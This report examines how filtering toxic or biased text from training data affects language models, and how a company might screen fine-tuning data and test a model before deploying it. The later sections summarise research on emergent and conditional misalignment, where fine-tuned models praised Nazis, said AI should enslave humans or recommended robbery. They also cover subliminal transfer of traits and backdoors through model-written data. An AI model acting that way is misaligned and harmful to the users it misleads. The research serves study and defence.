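In this comparison, the 4chan model keeps a large advantage on ToxiGen but has almost none on RealToxicityPrompts. The preference training result does not have this problem because the two models' losses were nearly equal (2.71 and 2.73).

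### Why exposure might make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than its activity has dimensions, so some concepts must share directions. For each concept i, the researchers define

entanglement = largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here v is a unit vector in a concept's direction. The value is 0 if a concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. At an angle of 60 degrees it is 0.5, so shifting the model one unit away from toxicity also shifts the other concept by half a unit. If the other concept were frank medical language, making the model less toxic would also make it worse at discussing medicine.

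Researchers first experimented with a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, those patterns were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of that group, its entanglement fell towards the average for the other patterns, about 0.8.

The researchers could not measure entanglement directly in OLMo-1B, so they compared how accurately probes detected toxicity in each model. The probes were more accurate on the model with 25% 4chan data, but only by about one percentage point on average. More of that model's heads had very accurate probes, which matters because steering uses only the best heads. The researchers also listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 11 were toxic for the 4chan model and about 6 for the other.

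This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Steering worked best at 10% 4chan data and less well above that, while the ability to detect toxicity kept improving up to 25%. How easily a developer can remove toxicity must therefore depend on more than how clearly the model represents it.

The experiment has other limits:

- The 4chan models trained on more text in total, and no comparison model received the same amount of extra harmless text.
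- 4chan posts differ from much of what a web filter removes, such as novels, news reports and reclaimed slurs. The results do not show that keeping those would help in the same way.
- Perspective scored all the output, so the results depend on one classifier's idea of toxicity.
- The best share of toxic text may be different for a larger model or a longer training run, and the team recommend finding it by experiment.

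The same tests included Nvidia's two labelling methods, MEDA and INST. They lowered ToxiGen scores to 22.0 and 19.0 but had little effect on RealToxicityPrompts, where the scores were 28.3 and 30.1.

### Effects on stereotypes

A model can write politely and still favour stereotypes, so researchers test for stereotyping separately. Two common tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, use pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. A model that does so in 600 of 1,000 pairs scores 60. A score of 50 means the model favours neither kind of sentence overall.

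Trhlik and colleagues used these tests to compare versions of BabyLM, the small corpus whose group mentions they had counted. Their model resembles BERT but trains in about 30 GPU hours rather than over 500, so they could run control experiments that the larger studies lack. Classifiers had flagged 3.39% of the corpus's sentences as toxic or hateful.

| Change to the corpus | Preference for stereotypes | Language and knowledge tests |
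|---|---|---|
| Drop all toxic sentences | Much lower | Slightly worse |
| Drop as many harmless sentences | No comparable drop | Slightly worse |
| Rewrite the toxic sentences | Only a little lower | Slightly better |
| Add copies with the gender swapped | Clearly lower | Slower progress, then almost as good |
| Duplicate as many random sentences | Slightly lower | As much worse as with swapped copies |

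More capable models tend to show stronger stereotypes on these tests, with a correlation of 0.83 between ability and bias across nine BabyLM models. A filter that merely damaged a model could therefore seem to reduce its bias. The control in the second row rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any smaller corpus would have produced a less biased model, because dropping harmless sentences did as much damage as dropping toxic ones but did not reduce bias as much.

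That control is also relevant to the loss that Longpre and colleagues measured. In BabyLM, the small drop in ability seems to have come entirely from training on less text. But BabyLM is tiny, and a model trained on it has no other text to make up for what is missing, so the cause of the loss could be different in a corpus the size of C4.

The team used Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, for the rewriting and discarded the 0.42% of sentences that it could not make harmless. They suggest that the rewritten text may have introduced Llama's own biases. The rewrites may also have kept the stereotypes in politer words.

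The counterfactual copies made the corpus about 59% longer. The duplication control shows that balancing the genders caused most of the reduction in stereotypes, and the result held across four training runs with different random seeds. In a related method, the team had a language model randomly change references to race and gender. This reduced stereotypes further and slightly improved the trained model's ability, perhaps because the rewriting also tidied up badly written sentences.

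These models fill in missing words rather than write text of their own, so the experiments cannot show whether a chatbot would express fewer stereotypes. Trhlik and colleagues present their method as a cheap way to find promising ideas, which developers would then need to test on larger models.

### When stereotypes appear in training

If models learn stereotypes from their data, the stereotypes should appear as a model learns which words occur together. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. The largest model had 13 billion parameters.

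In OLMo 2 1B, stereotype scores rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, when basic language ability was also improving fastest, and changed little after that. For each test pair, the researchers used pointwise mutual information to calculate how much more strongly the stereotyped words were associated in the pretraining corpus than the alternative words. The larger this difference was, the stronger the model's preference tended to be. This correlation was absent before training and present by step 2,000.

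This is good evidence that the data shapes the stereotypes, but it does not mean that any change to the data will reduce them. The same team compared 25 models of a billion parameters trained on different mixtures of text. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by quality had different effects in two corpora, shown here in percentage points:

| Corpus | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon and Common Crawl | +3.70 | +2.00 |
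| DCLM-Baseline | −1.85 | +1.00 |

Removing Reddit from the Dolma corpus moved the gender scores closer to 50 on both tests. But it moved the race scores in opposite directions, so a developer who used only one test could draw the wrong conclusion about racial bias.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers also compared ten models of 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. For the difference between two single runs, it would be about √2 times as large, or 1.7 and 1.2 points. Only the 3.70-point rise is much larger than this, though larger models may vary by a different amount. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19 points between seeds, so a single run is almost useless for judging a filter's effect on that category.

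None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a toxicity filter, so they do not contradict the BabyLM result. They do show why Trhlik's team would need to run the toxicity experiment several times, as they did with the counterfactual copies, to establish the size of the effect.

### Whether the data predicts a model's stories about workers

Thaler and colleagues tested the link between data and model with text that the models wrote themselves. After measuring the gender associations of 220 occupations in Dolma, they had three versions of OLMo 7B, which was trained on that corpus, write over three million texts about people in those occupations. This table gives the distance from an equal split for the data and for each model:

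| Sector | Dolma | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average over occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model closely followed the data but exaggerated the shortage of women in it. If the bias is towards men, a distance of 0.35 means 85% of the gendered texts are about men.

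This link was no longer as close after later training. The model with preference training wrote about women more often than men in most occupations, so healthcare support moved from near balance to about 87% women. Its average distance is the same as Dolma's, but they lean in different directions. Occupations associated with men in the data still had relatively few women in its text.

The balance of the fine-tuning data does not fully explain the change. In the first fine-tuning dataset, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. That was more balanced than Dolma, but a model that copied that ratio would still write mostly about men. The comparison is also imperfect because the base model completed sentences, while the other two answered questions.

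Gadhia and colleagues found a similar shift in OLMo 3, a newer model. They asked the model for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating the person's gender, and used another model to identify the gender in each story. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high as in the base model after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times as high after preference training, and 3.14 times as high after a last stage that rewards answers a program can check. The uncertainty ranges for the three stages overlap, so the increase from the base model is better established than the increases between stages.

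This can leave stereotypes in place. Suppose the base model portrays 5% of carpenters and 90% of nurses as women. Multiplying the odds that a character is a woman by 3.14 raises those shares to 14% and 97%. Women appear more often in both jobs, but carpenters are still mostly men and nurses are almost all women.

Nobody could have predicted this result from the fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 either. That data has slightly more female words than male ones, and its occupations are mostly male. Auditing it would therefore have been a poor substitute for testing the model.

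### Does later training remove what the model learned?

Yahia and colleagues concluded that training after pretraining changes bias very little. They measured which of two given sentences a model assigns a higher probability. Their result can be consistent with the large shifts in the stories, because a model can write about women more often in every job and still rank the jobs in the same order.

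They also looked for the parts of a model that produce its preference. The procedure, known as activation patching, works as follows:

1. Measure how much more likely the model finds the stereotyped sentences than the alternatives.
2. Add random noise to the words that name the group, which weakens the preference.
3. Restore the original activity at one point in the network and measure how much of the preference returns.

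The share that returns is

recovery = (restored preference − noisy preference) / (original preference − noisy preference)

If the preference is 0.10 at first, 0.02 with noise and 0.08 after the repair, the repair recovers 0.06 of the 0.08 lost, or 75%. A high recovery means this part of the network helps produce the stereotype.

In small OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models, the same parts of the model mattered to its preferences before and after post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Activity copied from either version also worked almost as well in the other. The strength of those preferences changed somewhat. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

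The researchers infer that developers need to address bias during pretraining. Their results support this for the kind of general post-training these models received, but they did not test post-training designed to reduce stereotypes, which might have a larger effect.

### Which results conflict

The studies of toxicity agree that removing toxic text makes a base model write less of it, and that keeping toxic text makes the model better at recognising it. The study by Li and colleagues differs from the earlier ones mainly because they also tested the models after treatment. A company that runs a base model directly would have good reason to prefer a filtered one, while a company that uses preference training might do better with some toxic text in the corpus.

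The results on stereotypes are also compatible with those of Li's team. The claim that women are too emotional to lead is a stereotype but might get a low toxicity score. Dropping toxic sentences could therefore reduce stereotypes even if it made toxic output harder to remove later. To find out whether both effects occur in one model, a team would have to test the same filtered and unfiltered models for toxicity and stereotypes, before and after post-training.

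Studies disagree about why filtering reduces general ability. The BabyLM controls suggest that the cause is the loss of text, while the C4 results suggest that the content of the removed pages also matters. Settling this would require an experiment on a large corpus that compares filtering with removing the same amount of text at random.

When developers combine several methods, the results don't show how much each one contributed. *Safety Pretraining*, for example, reports a safer model with 1.7 billion parameters, but the model's developers used filtering, rewriting, refusals and labels together.

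### Larger models and other kinds of text

The models in these tests of toxicity filters had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and how the results would change with size is hard to predict. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), large models trained for long enough can benefit even from text that quality filters would discard, although such text harms models trained with little computation. Filtering might therefore hurt large models more than small ones when text is scarce. But Rathi and Radford found that removing medical text suppressed medical knowledge more effectively in larger models.

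Results from filtering out dangerous knowledge may not apply to abusive text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats gave lasting protection, but notes that other researchers had less consistent results with toxic text.

Adding good examples may also work better than removing bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than only filtering out discussion of misbehaving ones. The closest equivalent for demographic bias is the gender-swapped text in the BabyLM experiments. None of these studies tested that text on a large generative model.

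## Screening in a company's deployment of generative AI

Most companies that deploy a language model use one that a supplier has pretrained. They connect it to their documents, run guardrails while people use it, and perhaps fine-tune it on their own records. The supplier has already decided what to filter from the pretraining corpus, so the company can only ask about those decisions and test the resulting model.

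### Questions for the supplier

The transparency index by Wan and colleagues is a useful source of questions. Its criteria on data processing ask which methods a developer uses, for what purpose, and how it carries them out. IBM earned all three points without giving a threshold or an error rate for its HAP filter, so a company should ask for those as well. These are some of the questions, with the answers IBM gave the index about its Granite models:

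| Question | IBM's answer |
|---|---|
| Where does the text come from? | Mainly two public web corpora, IBM's own crawls and two collections of code, plus data licensed from four organisations |
| How do you filter harmful text? | A website blocklist, then HAP classifiers |
| What is the threshold for harmful text, and how much did the filter remove? | Not stated in its answers on data processing |
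| How often does the filter wrongly flag text about each group? | Not stated there either |
| Which languages does the corpus contain? | Twelve, with English making up about 80% of documents |
| Which outsiders have had access to the data? | An auditor, Schellman, and staff of IBM's subsidiary Red Hat |
| Do you train on customers' prompts? | No |
| How much notice do you give before withdrawing a version? | At least 90 days on IBM's own platform |

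IBM keeps text in Czech and Korean, but neither is among the 11 languages that its researchers listed for their HAP detectors. A company that plans to serve Korean customers should ask how IBM screened the Korean text.

Suppliers that sell mainly to businesses tend to disclose more. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78 points out of 100. A middle group that includes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. A company whose supplier won't answer its questions has to rely more on its own tests.

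### IBM's Granite pipeline

IBM has published more about its filtering than most suppliers. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes how staff vet each source, tag every document with details such as its licence, and pass the data through a company-wide governance review. They also keep a record of most of what they discard. The processing then runs in this order, according to IBM's answers to the index:

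1. Remove code whose licence does not permit free reuse.
2. Remove everything from websites on a blocklist of pirated or harmful content.
3. Extract the text from web pages and PDF files.
4. Identify the language and keep the twelve chosen ones.
5. Remove exact and near duplicates.
6. Score the text with HAP classifiers and remove what they flag. Malware filtering happens at this stage too.
7. Remove low-quality documents, such as pages that consist almost entirely of bullet points.
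8. Score the examples meant for fine-tuning on difficulty and quality.

This order saves computation because the blocklist and the removal of duplicates leave less text for the classifiers to score.

Sample (2023), in *Granite*, quotes an IBM director who describes the HAP step in more detail for an earlier version, Granite 13B. Software split the text into sentences, annotated them for hate, abuse and profanity, added annotations for quality and blocked websites, and then filtered the text. Because annotation is separate from filtering, a developer can try a different threshold without running the classifier again.

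According to the same account, processing cut the data from 6.48 to 2.07 terabytes, a fall of 68%. That reduction also reflects text extraction and the removal of duplicates, unwanted languages and low-quality pages, so it does not measure how much of the text was harmful. IBM did not say how much the HAP filter removed on its own.

IBM estimates that Granite 3 8B cost $10 million to build, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pretraining run.

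Nearly all of this is IBM's own account. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists IBM among seven companies that wrote their own reports for the transparency index. The index team then judged whether each disclosure was clear enough to earn a point. They could confirm that IBM had published its model weights and described its filters, but they did not rerun the filters or measure what the filters missed. They also gave IBM a point for explaining why it had not measured the effect of its later safety training.

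IBM Research says that the team filtered the data for bias as well as hate speech and profanity. The bias claim has less support than the rest, because none of the eight steps in the answers to the index is a bias filter. The auditor had direct access to the data as part of certification under ISO 42001, but that standard concerns how an organisation manages its AI work, so a certificate is not evidence of a classifier's accuracy.

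### Fine-tuning on 50,000 customer-service transcripts

Suppose a phone company wants a model to answer customers' messages and has 50,000 transcripts of chats with its human agents. Many of the customers were angry, and some swore. The model will receive messages from such customers too, so its training data needs to include good agents' replies to them.

In training, the model reads the conversation so far, including the customer's messages, and learns to produce the agent's next reply. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained their models this way by applying a loss mask to everything except the assistant's answers. The phone company should check that its training software does the same, because without the mask the model would also learn to write the customers' insults.

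The two sides of the conversation therefore need different rules:

| Content | In a customer's message | In an agent's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing | Keep | Send to a reviewer |
| Abuse | Keep if the agent handled it well | Remove |
| Hate | Keep a limited number of cases with good replies | Remove |
| A slur that someone quotes in a complaint | Keep | Let a reviewer decide |
| Names, addresses and account numbers | Replace with placeholders | Replace with placeholders |

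Suppose a classifier screens 50,000 transcripts and flags customers' messages in 4,000 and agents' replies in 400, with 100 transcripts in both groups. Deleting every transcript with a flagged message would remove 4,300, or 8.6%, including almost every example of an agent calling someone down. With separate rules for customers and agents, reviewers read only the 400 transcripts with flagged replies. If they delete the 150 they find unacceptable, 49,850 transcripts remain.

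The company could instead mask the bad replies and keep the rest of each transcript. This works well for an isolated swear word, but less well if the agent's rudeness shaped the rest of the conversation, because the model would still learn from the apology or argument that followed.

None of this detects unequal treatment. Agents might have been equally polite to everyone but offered refunds less often to customers with foreign names. To detect such a difference, the company would have to compare outcomes for similar complaints, using the measures for labelled data. It may not know its customers' backgrounds, but it could at least compare outcomes by the language they wrote in.

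### Estimating what the filter missed

The classifier did not flag agents' replies in 49,600 of the transcripts. To estimate how many of these are harmful anyway, reviewers can read a random sample. Suppose they read 300 and find nothing wrong. If the true share of harmful transcripts is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

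p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the company can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the unflagged transcripts are harmful, which is still up to about 490 transcripts. A handy approximation for a sample with no harmful items is 3 divided by the sample size. Other results give other bounds:

| Transcripts read | Harmful ones found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
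| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful reply they read. If they notice only 80% of them, the bound for 300 clean transcripts rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

The sample must also be random and include enough transcripts from each group the company cares about. If 500 of the transcripts are in Spanish, a random 300 will contain about three of them, too few to show whether the filter works in Spanish. The company should draw a separate sample from those 500.

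### Retrieval documents

The phone company's model will also look up manuals, price lists and policies. FINOS's *Data Filtering From External Knowledge Bases*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends filtering such documents before they enter the search index, checking the model's answers as a second layer, and regularly sampling the processed data for anything the filter missed. The guidance covers confidential information, but the same steps suit abusive text.

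The rules for deletion should depend on who wrote the document. Customer reviews and forum posts can contain anything, and the company loses little by leaving out the abusive ones. But its own harassment policy may list slurs as examples of banned language, and an assistant for staff must be able to find that policy. Tagging the passage as quoting offensive terms is better here than deleting it.

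Retrieval systems usually split documents into short passages, which can separate a warning from the text it applies to. The sentence "Staff must never say the following to a customer" may end up in one passage and the list of insults in the next, so the model could retrieve the list without the warning. Screening should therefore cover the passages as the model will receive them, and an important warning should appear in every passage that needs it.

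A toxicity classifier will also pass old rules that are politely worded but discriminatory, such as an instruction to ask a married woman for her husband's signature. People who know the current policy have to find these. FINOS suggests giving users a way to report problems, which would help because documents change more often than a model does.

### Guardrails for customers and for the model

Input and output guardrails need different rules for the same reason that the two sides of a transcript do. Customers swore in 8% of the phone company's transcripts, so an input guardrail that blocked swearing would turn away about one customer in twelve, many of whom would have serious complaints. The input guardrail should instead check for threats and attempts to manipulate the model. The output guardrail can be much stricter, since the company doesn't need the model to swear.

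If harmful text is rare, most of the text an output guardrail blocks will be harmless, as with a filter on a large corpus. If 10 of 10,000 replies a day are abusive, a guardrail that catches 80% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 8 abusive replies and about 100 harmless ones. The company can limit the damage by having the model try again or passing the chat to a person instead of ending it.

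The company should also count how often each guardrail blocks customers, broken down by the language or dialect they write in. If a guardrail makes the same errors that lead a filter to remove a dialect from a corpus, it would deny service to people who speak that dialect.

A company should find out whether the supplier's safety claims depend on using a guardrail. IBM's planned bug bounty for Granite, for example, was to first target harmful output that gets past Granite Guardian, IBM's own guardrail model. A customer who runs Granite without Granite Guardian lacks a protection that is part of that test.

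### Reusing logs

After a few months, the phone company will have logs of real conversations and may want to fine-tune the model on them. IBM does not use customers' prompts from its platform to train Granite, while OpenAI's training data includes text from users of its products. The company should therefore check its supplier's terms and decide what to do with its own copy of the logs.

Logs need more screening than the original transcripts. Their replies have already passed the output guardrail, so running the same classifier again will find almost nothing. A different classifier, or people reading a random sample, is more likely to find what the guardrail missed.

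Some users will have provoked the model on purpose, and a reply that nobody complained about is not necessarily good. The safest replies to reuse are those that a human agent approved or corrected. The model wrote the rest itself, and training on them can reinforce its mistakes even if every sentence is polite.

### When polite data causes bad behaviour

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The answers contained no comments or abuse. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. The harmful answers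 included praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The team concluded that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. A HAP filter would have removed nothing from any of these datasets.

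Bad advice has the same effect and is closer to what a company might have in its records. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. The model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder for a reviewer to notice, caused slightly more misbehaviour than absurd ones.

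For the phone company, the equivalent would be agents politely telling customers that a refundable fee was non-refundable. A reviewer checking only for rudeness would approve those answers, so someone also needs to check a sample of replies against company policy.

The risk from real transcripts is probably lower than these experiments suggest. In most of them, the training answers were all bad and all written by a language model. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on wrong answers written by people, broad misbehaviour appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

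### Tests with profane data

Profanity can cause a milder version of the effect. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025), a forum post, describes an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Llama wrote factual answers about Wikipedia topics, and another model added swearing without changing the facts. Two models then rejected any answers that insulted the reader or a group, leaving about 2,000 for fine-tuning.

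The fine-tuned model became rude and sometimes selfish or incoherent. The author read the 75 answers that an automatic judge had scored worst and found that only a minority were malicious. The post gives the number as "1075", probably a misprint for 10 of 75. The judge had marked down many harmless answers for swearing, even after the author told it to ignore tone.

This result rests on one small model and mostly on one person's judgement, so it is weak evidence about how much harm to expect. But Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, also reports misbehaviour after training on harmless but scatological answers. Both results support a strict rule for the agents' side of the transcripts, but neither shows harm from swearing on the customers' side, which the loss mask excludes from what the model learns to write.

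### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

A company might hope that a few bad examples among many good ones do no harm. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this with recipes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 80% ordinary recipes and 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, then asked general questions and versions that mentioned the sea. These are the shares of harmful answers:

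| Question | General version | Version about the sea |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| What to do when bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |

The model seemed safe until a question resembled the bad part of its training data. This effect was more extreme with insecure code. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o almost never misbehaved on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were harmful when the prompt asked for them in a code format.

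More training on good examples may hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on 200 good examples removed the misbehaviour that insecure code had caused. But Dubiński and colleagues still found misbehaviour after up to 10,000 good examples when the prompt included a cue from the code data. Wang's team had tested with general questions, which would not reveal misbehaviour that depends on such a cue.

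Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 12 combinations of models and datasets in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. The closer a test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation, the more harmful the answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The most informative test questions for the phone company are therefore those that resemble its own transcripts.

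A supplier's filtering does not prevent narrow fine-tuning from making a model misaligned either. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that all four of its models became misaligned after such fine-tuning, including one whose developers had filtered its pretraining data.

Newer models may be less susceptible. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and measured the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour:

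change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gives discriminatory answers 4% of the time before fine-tuning and 10% afterwards, the change is 0.06 / 0.96, or about 0.06. A value of 1 would mean every answer had become bad. The average change was largest for Ministral 3 14B, at 0.565. It was smallest for the two most recent models, at 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B.

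That is encouraging, but each combination had only one training run. Qwen's design may also have limited how much the fine-tuning method could alter it. Gemma's average is low despite a change of 0.425 in deception.

### Traits passed on through model-written data

Companies often use a language model to write extra training examples, and such text can carry traits that nobody can see in it. In subliminal learning, first reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" by training on text that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

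1. Tell the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as wolves.
2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except such numbers and the marks between them.
4. Fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The unmodified student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Fine-tuning with the model's standard instructions in the prompt raised this to as much as 50.4%. When the instructions called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9%. The training data contained no words, so no word list or toxicity classifier could have prevented the increase.

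The effect is fragile, however. The researchers used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was strong only for some sizes of add-on, and it disappeared when they trained all of the weights. It also depended on the instructions before the question. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard instructions used in its training. A deployed assistant often runs with the same instructions used in its fine-tuning, so a company can't count on a difference in instructions to protect it.

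Other research suggests the problem goes beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student can also acquire learned skills in this way, as well as backdoors, which change the model's behaviour when a trigger appears in the prompt. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that earlier methods for detecting or reducing the effect require knowing which trait to look for, and a company usually doesn't know that.

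The simplest precaution is to record which model wrote each example and what instructions and training that model had. Traits pass most reliably between models that come from the same base model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). The company should be especially careful with text from another fine-tuned version of its own model, including the company's own logs. Text from an unrelated model carries less risk, but traits can still pass when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects.

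A company can ask its supplier for the same information. IBM names the five models that generated synthetic training data for Granite, two of which are its own.

### Testing the finished model

Because screening the data cannot rule out these effects, the phone company has to test the fine-tuned model and compare it with the model it started from. It needs several kinds of prompt:

| Test | Example | Problem it can reveal |
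|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | A question about a bill | Wrong or rude replies |
| Angry customers | The same question with swearing | Replies that copy the customer's tone |
| Paired customers | The same complaint under different names or in different dialects | Unequal offers or politeness |
| Unrelated questions | A request for ways to make money | Broad misbehaviour |
| Unrelated questions in the transcript format | The same request, with the company's usual instructions before it | Misbehaviour that the training format triggers |
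| Retrieval | A question whose answer is next to a quoted slur | Offensive text copied from documents |

Each behaviour needs its own score. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code gave no harmful answers to the eight questions that researchers most often use, but their discrimination score changed by 0.18. A company that ran only those eight questions would have missed this change.

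A company also needs to sample many answers to each prompt, because a model's output varies. One of the questions about the sea produced a harmful answer 4.3% of the time. At that rate, a sample of ten answers has a 64% chance of containing no harmful ones. With 100 answers, that chance falls to about 1%.

An automatic judge can score most of the answers, but people should read a sample, especially of those with bad scores. The profanity experiment shows that a judge would exaggerate the damage if it counted every swear word as a sign of malice, and would miss politely worded lies if it checked only for swearing.

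The company should run the tests both with and without its guardrails. The results with guardrails are closer to what customers will see, while those without show how much the company relies on a classifier that sometimes fails.

### Who approves release

A company has to decide which results are good enough, preferably before it sees them. IBM holds back a Granite model if it scores below 0.8 on AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers. The score is an average over seven categories, including discrimination and explicit content. Granite 3.0 8B scored between 0.81 and 0.87 in every category.

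An average can hide a serious weakness, though. A model that scored 0.87 in six categories and 0.45 for discrimination would average 0.81 and pass. The phone company should set a separate minimum score for each category, with higher minimums for the behaviours that would harm its customers most.

The team that built the system can run the tests but should not approve its release, because the team has a deadline to meet. That decision should go to a named person outside the team who understands the risks and has the authority to stop the launch. In a large company, this might be the head of risk or compliance, advised by customer service and by people who speak the customers' languages. The approver should see the share of data that each filter removed, the results of the sampling check, the test scores and any failures that the team proposes to accept.

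Approval should cover one combination of base model, fine-tuning data, instructions and guardrails. If any of these changes, the team should repeat the tests, even if the supplier calls it a minor update. If the supplier gives 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model, a company that has kept its test prompts and pass marks can test the replacement in time. Retrieval documents may change every day, so the approver cannot sign off each one and should approve the screening procedure instead.

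## Legal requirements and the records they call for

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States do not order developers to remove hateful or profane text from training data. They require other things, such as checking data for bias, publishing a description of it or keeping records about it. China does expect developers to filter, and a national standard gives sample sizes and pass rates. This was the position in early December 2026:

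| Rule | Who it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Binding, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Binding since August 2023 |
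| China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | The same companies | Recommended, in effect since November 2025 |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Voluntary |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to the public | Binding since January 2026 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Developers and users of systems that influence important decisions about people | Signed, but its duties start on 1 January 2027 |
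| US order on ideological neutrality | Federal agencies, and their suppliers through contracts | In force since July 2025 |

### The EU's duty to examine data for bias

The AI Act has its most detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses people's credit or marks exams. A chatbot that answers questions about phone bills would not normally count. Under Article 10, the provider of a high-risk system must:

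- examine its training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
- identify gaps in the data and ways to fill them
- use data that is sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for

The article singles out cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a company retrains a model on its own logs.

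Article 10 sets no formula or pass mark. A company that trains a model on past hiring decisions could compare acceptance rates between groups, but it has to choose the reference for that comparison and defend its choice. Profanity matters only if it contributes to one of the listed harms.

Technical standards were supposed to fill in the details. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one such standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

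This delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of Article 10 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

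Since 2 December 2026, the same regulation has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider can avoid liability for a general-purpose system by adopting adequate safeguards, and the regulation's preamble lists data cleaning as one of them. These rules matter mainly to developers of image and video models.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

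A company can't check whether its hiring data disadvantages an ethnic group unless it knows or can estimate the applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law restricts the use of such information, along with data on religion, health, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the 2026 regulation added, allows its use for detecting and correcting bias if the company meets six conditions:

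1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
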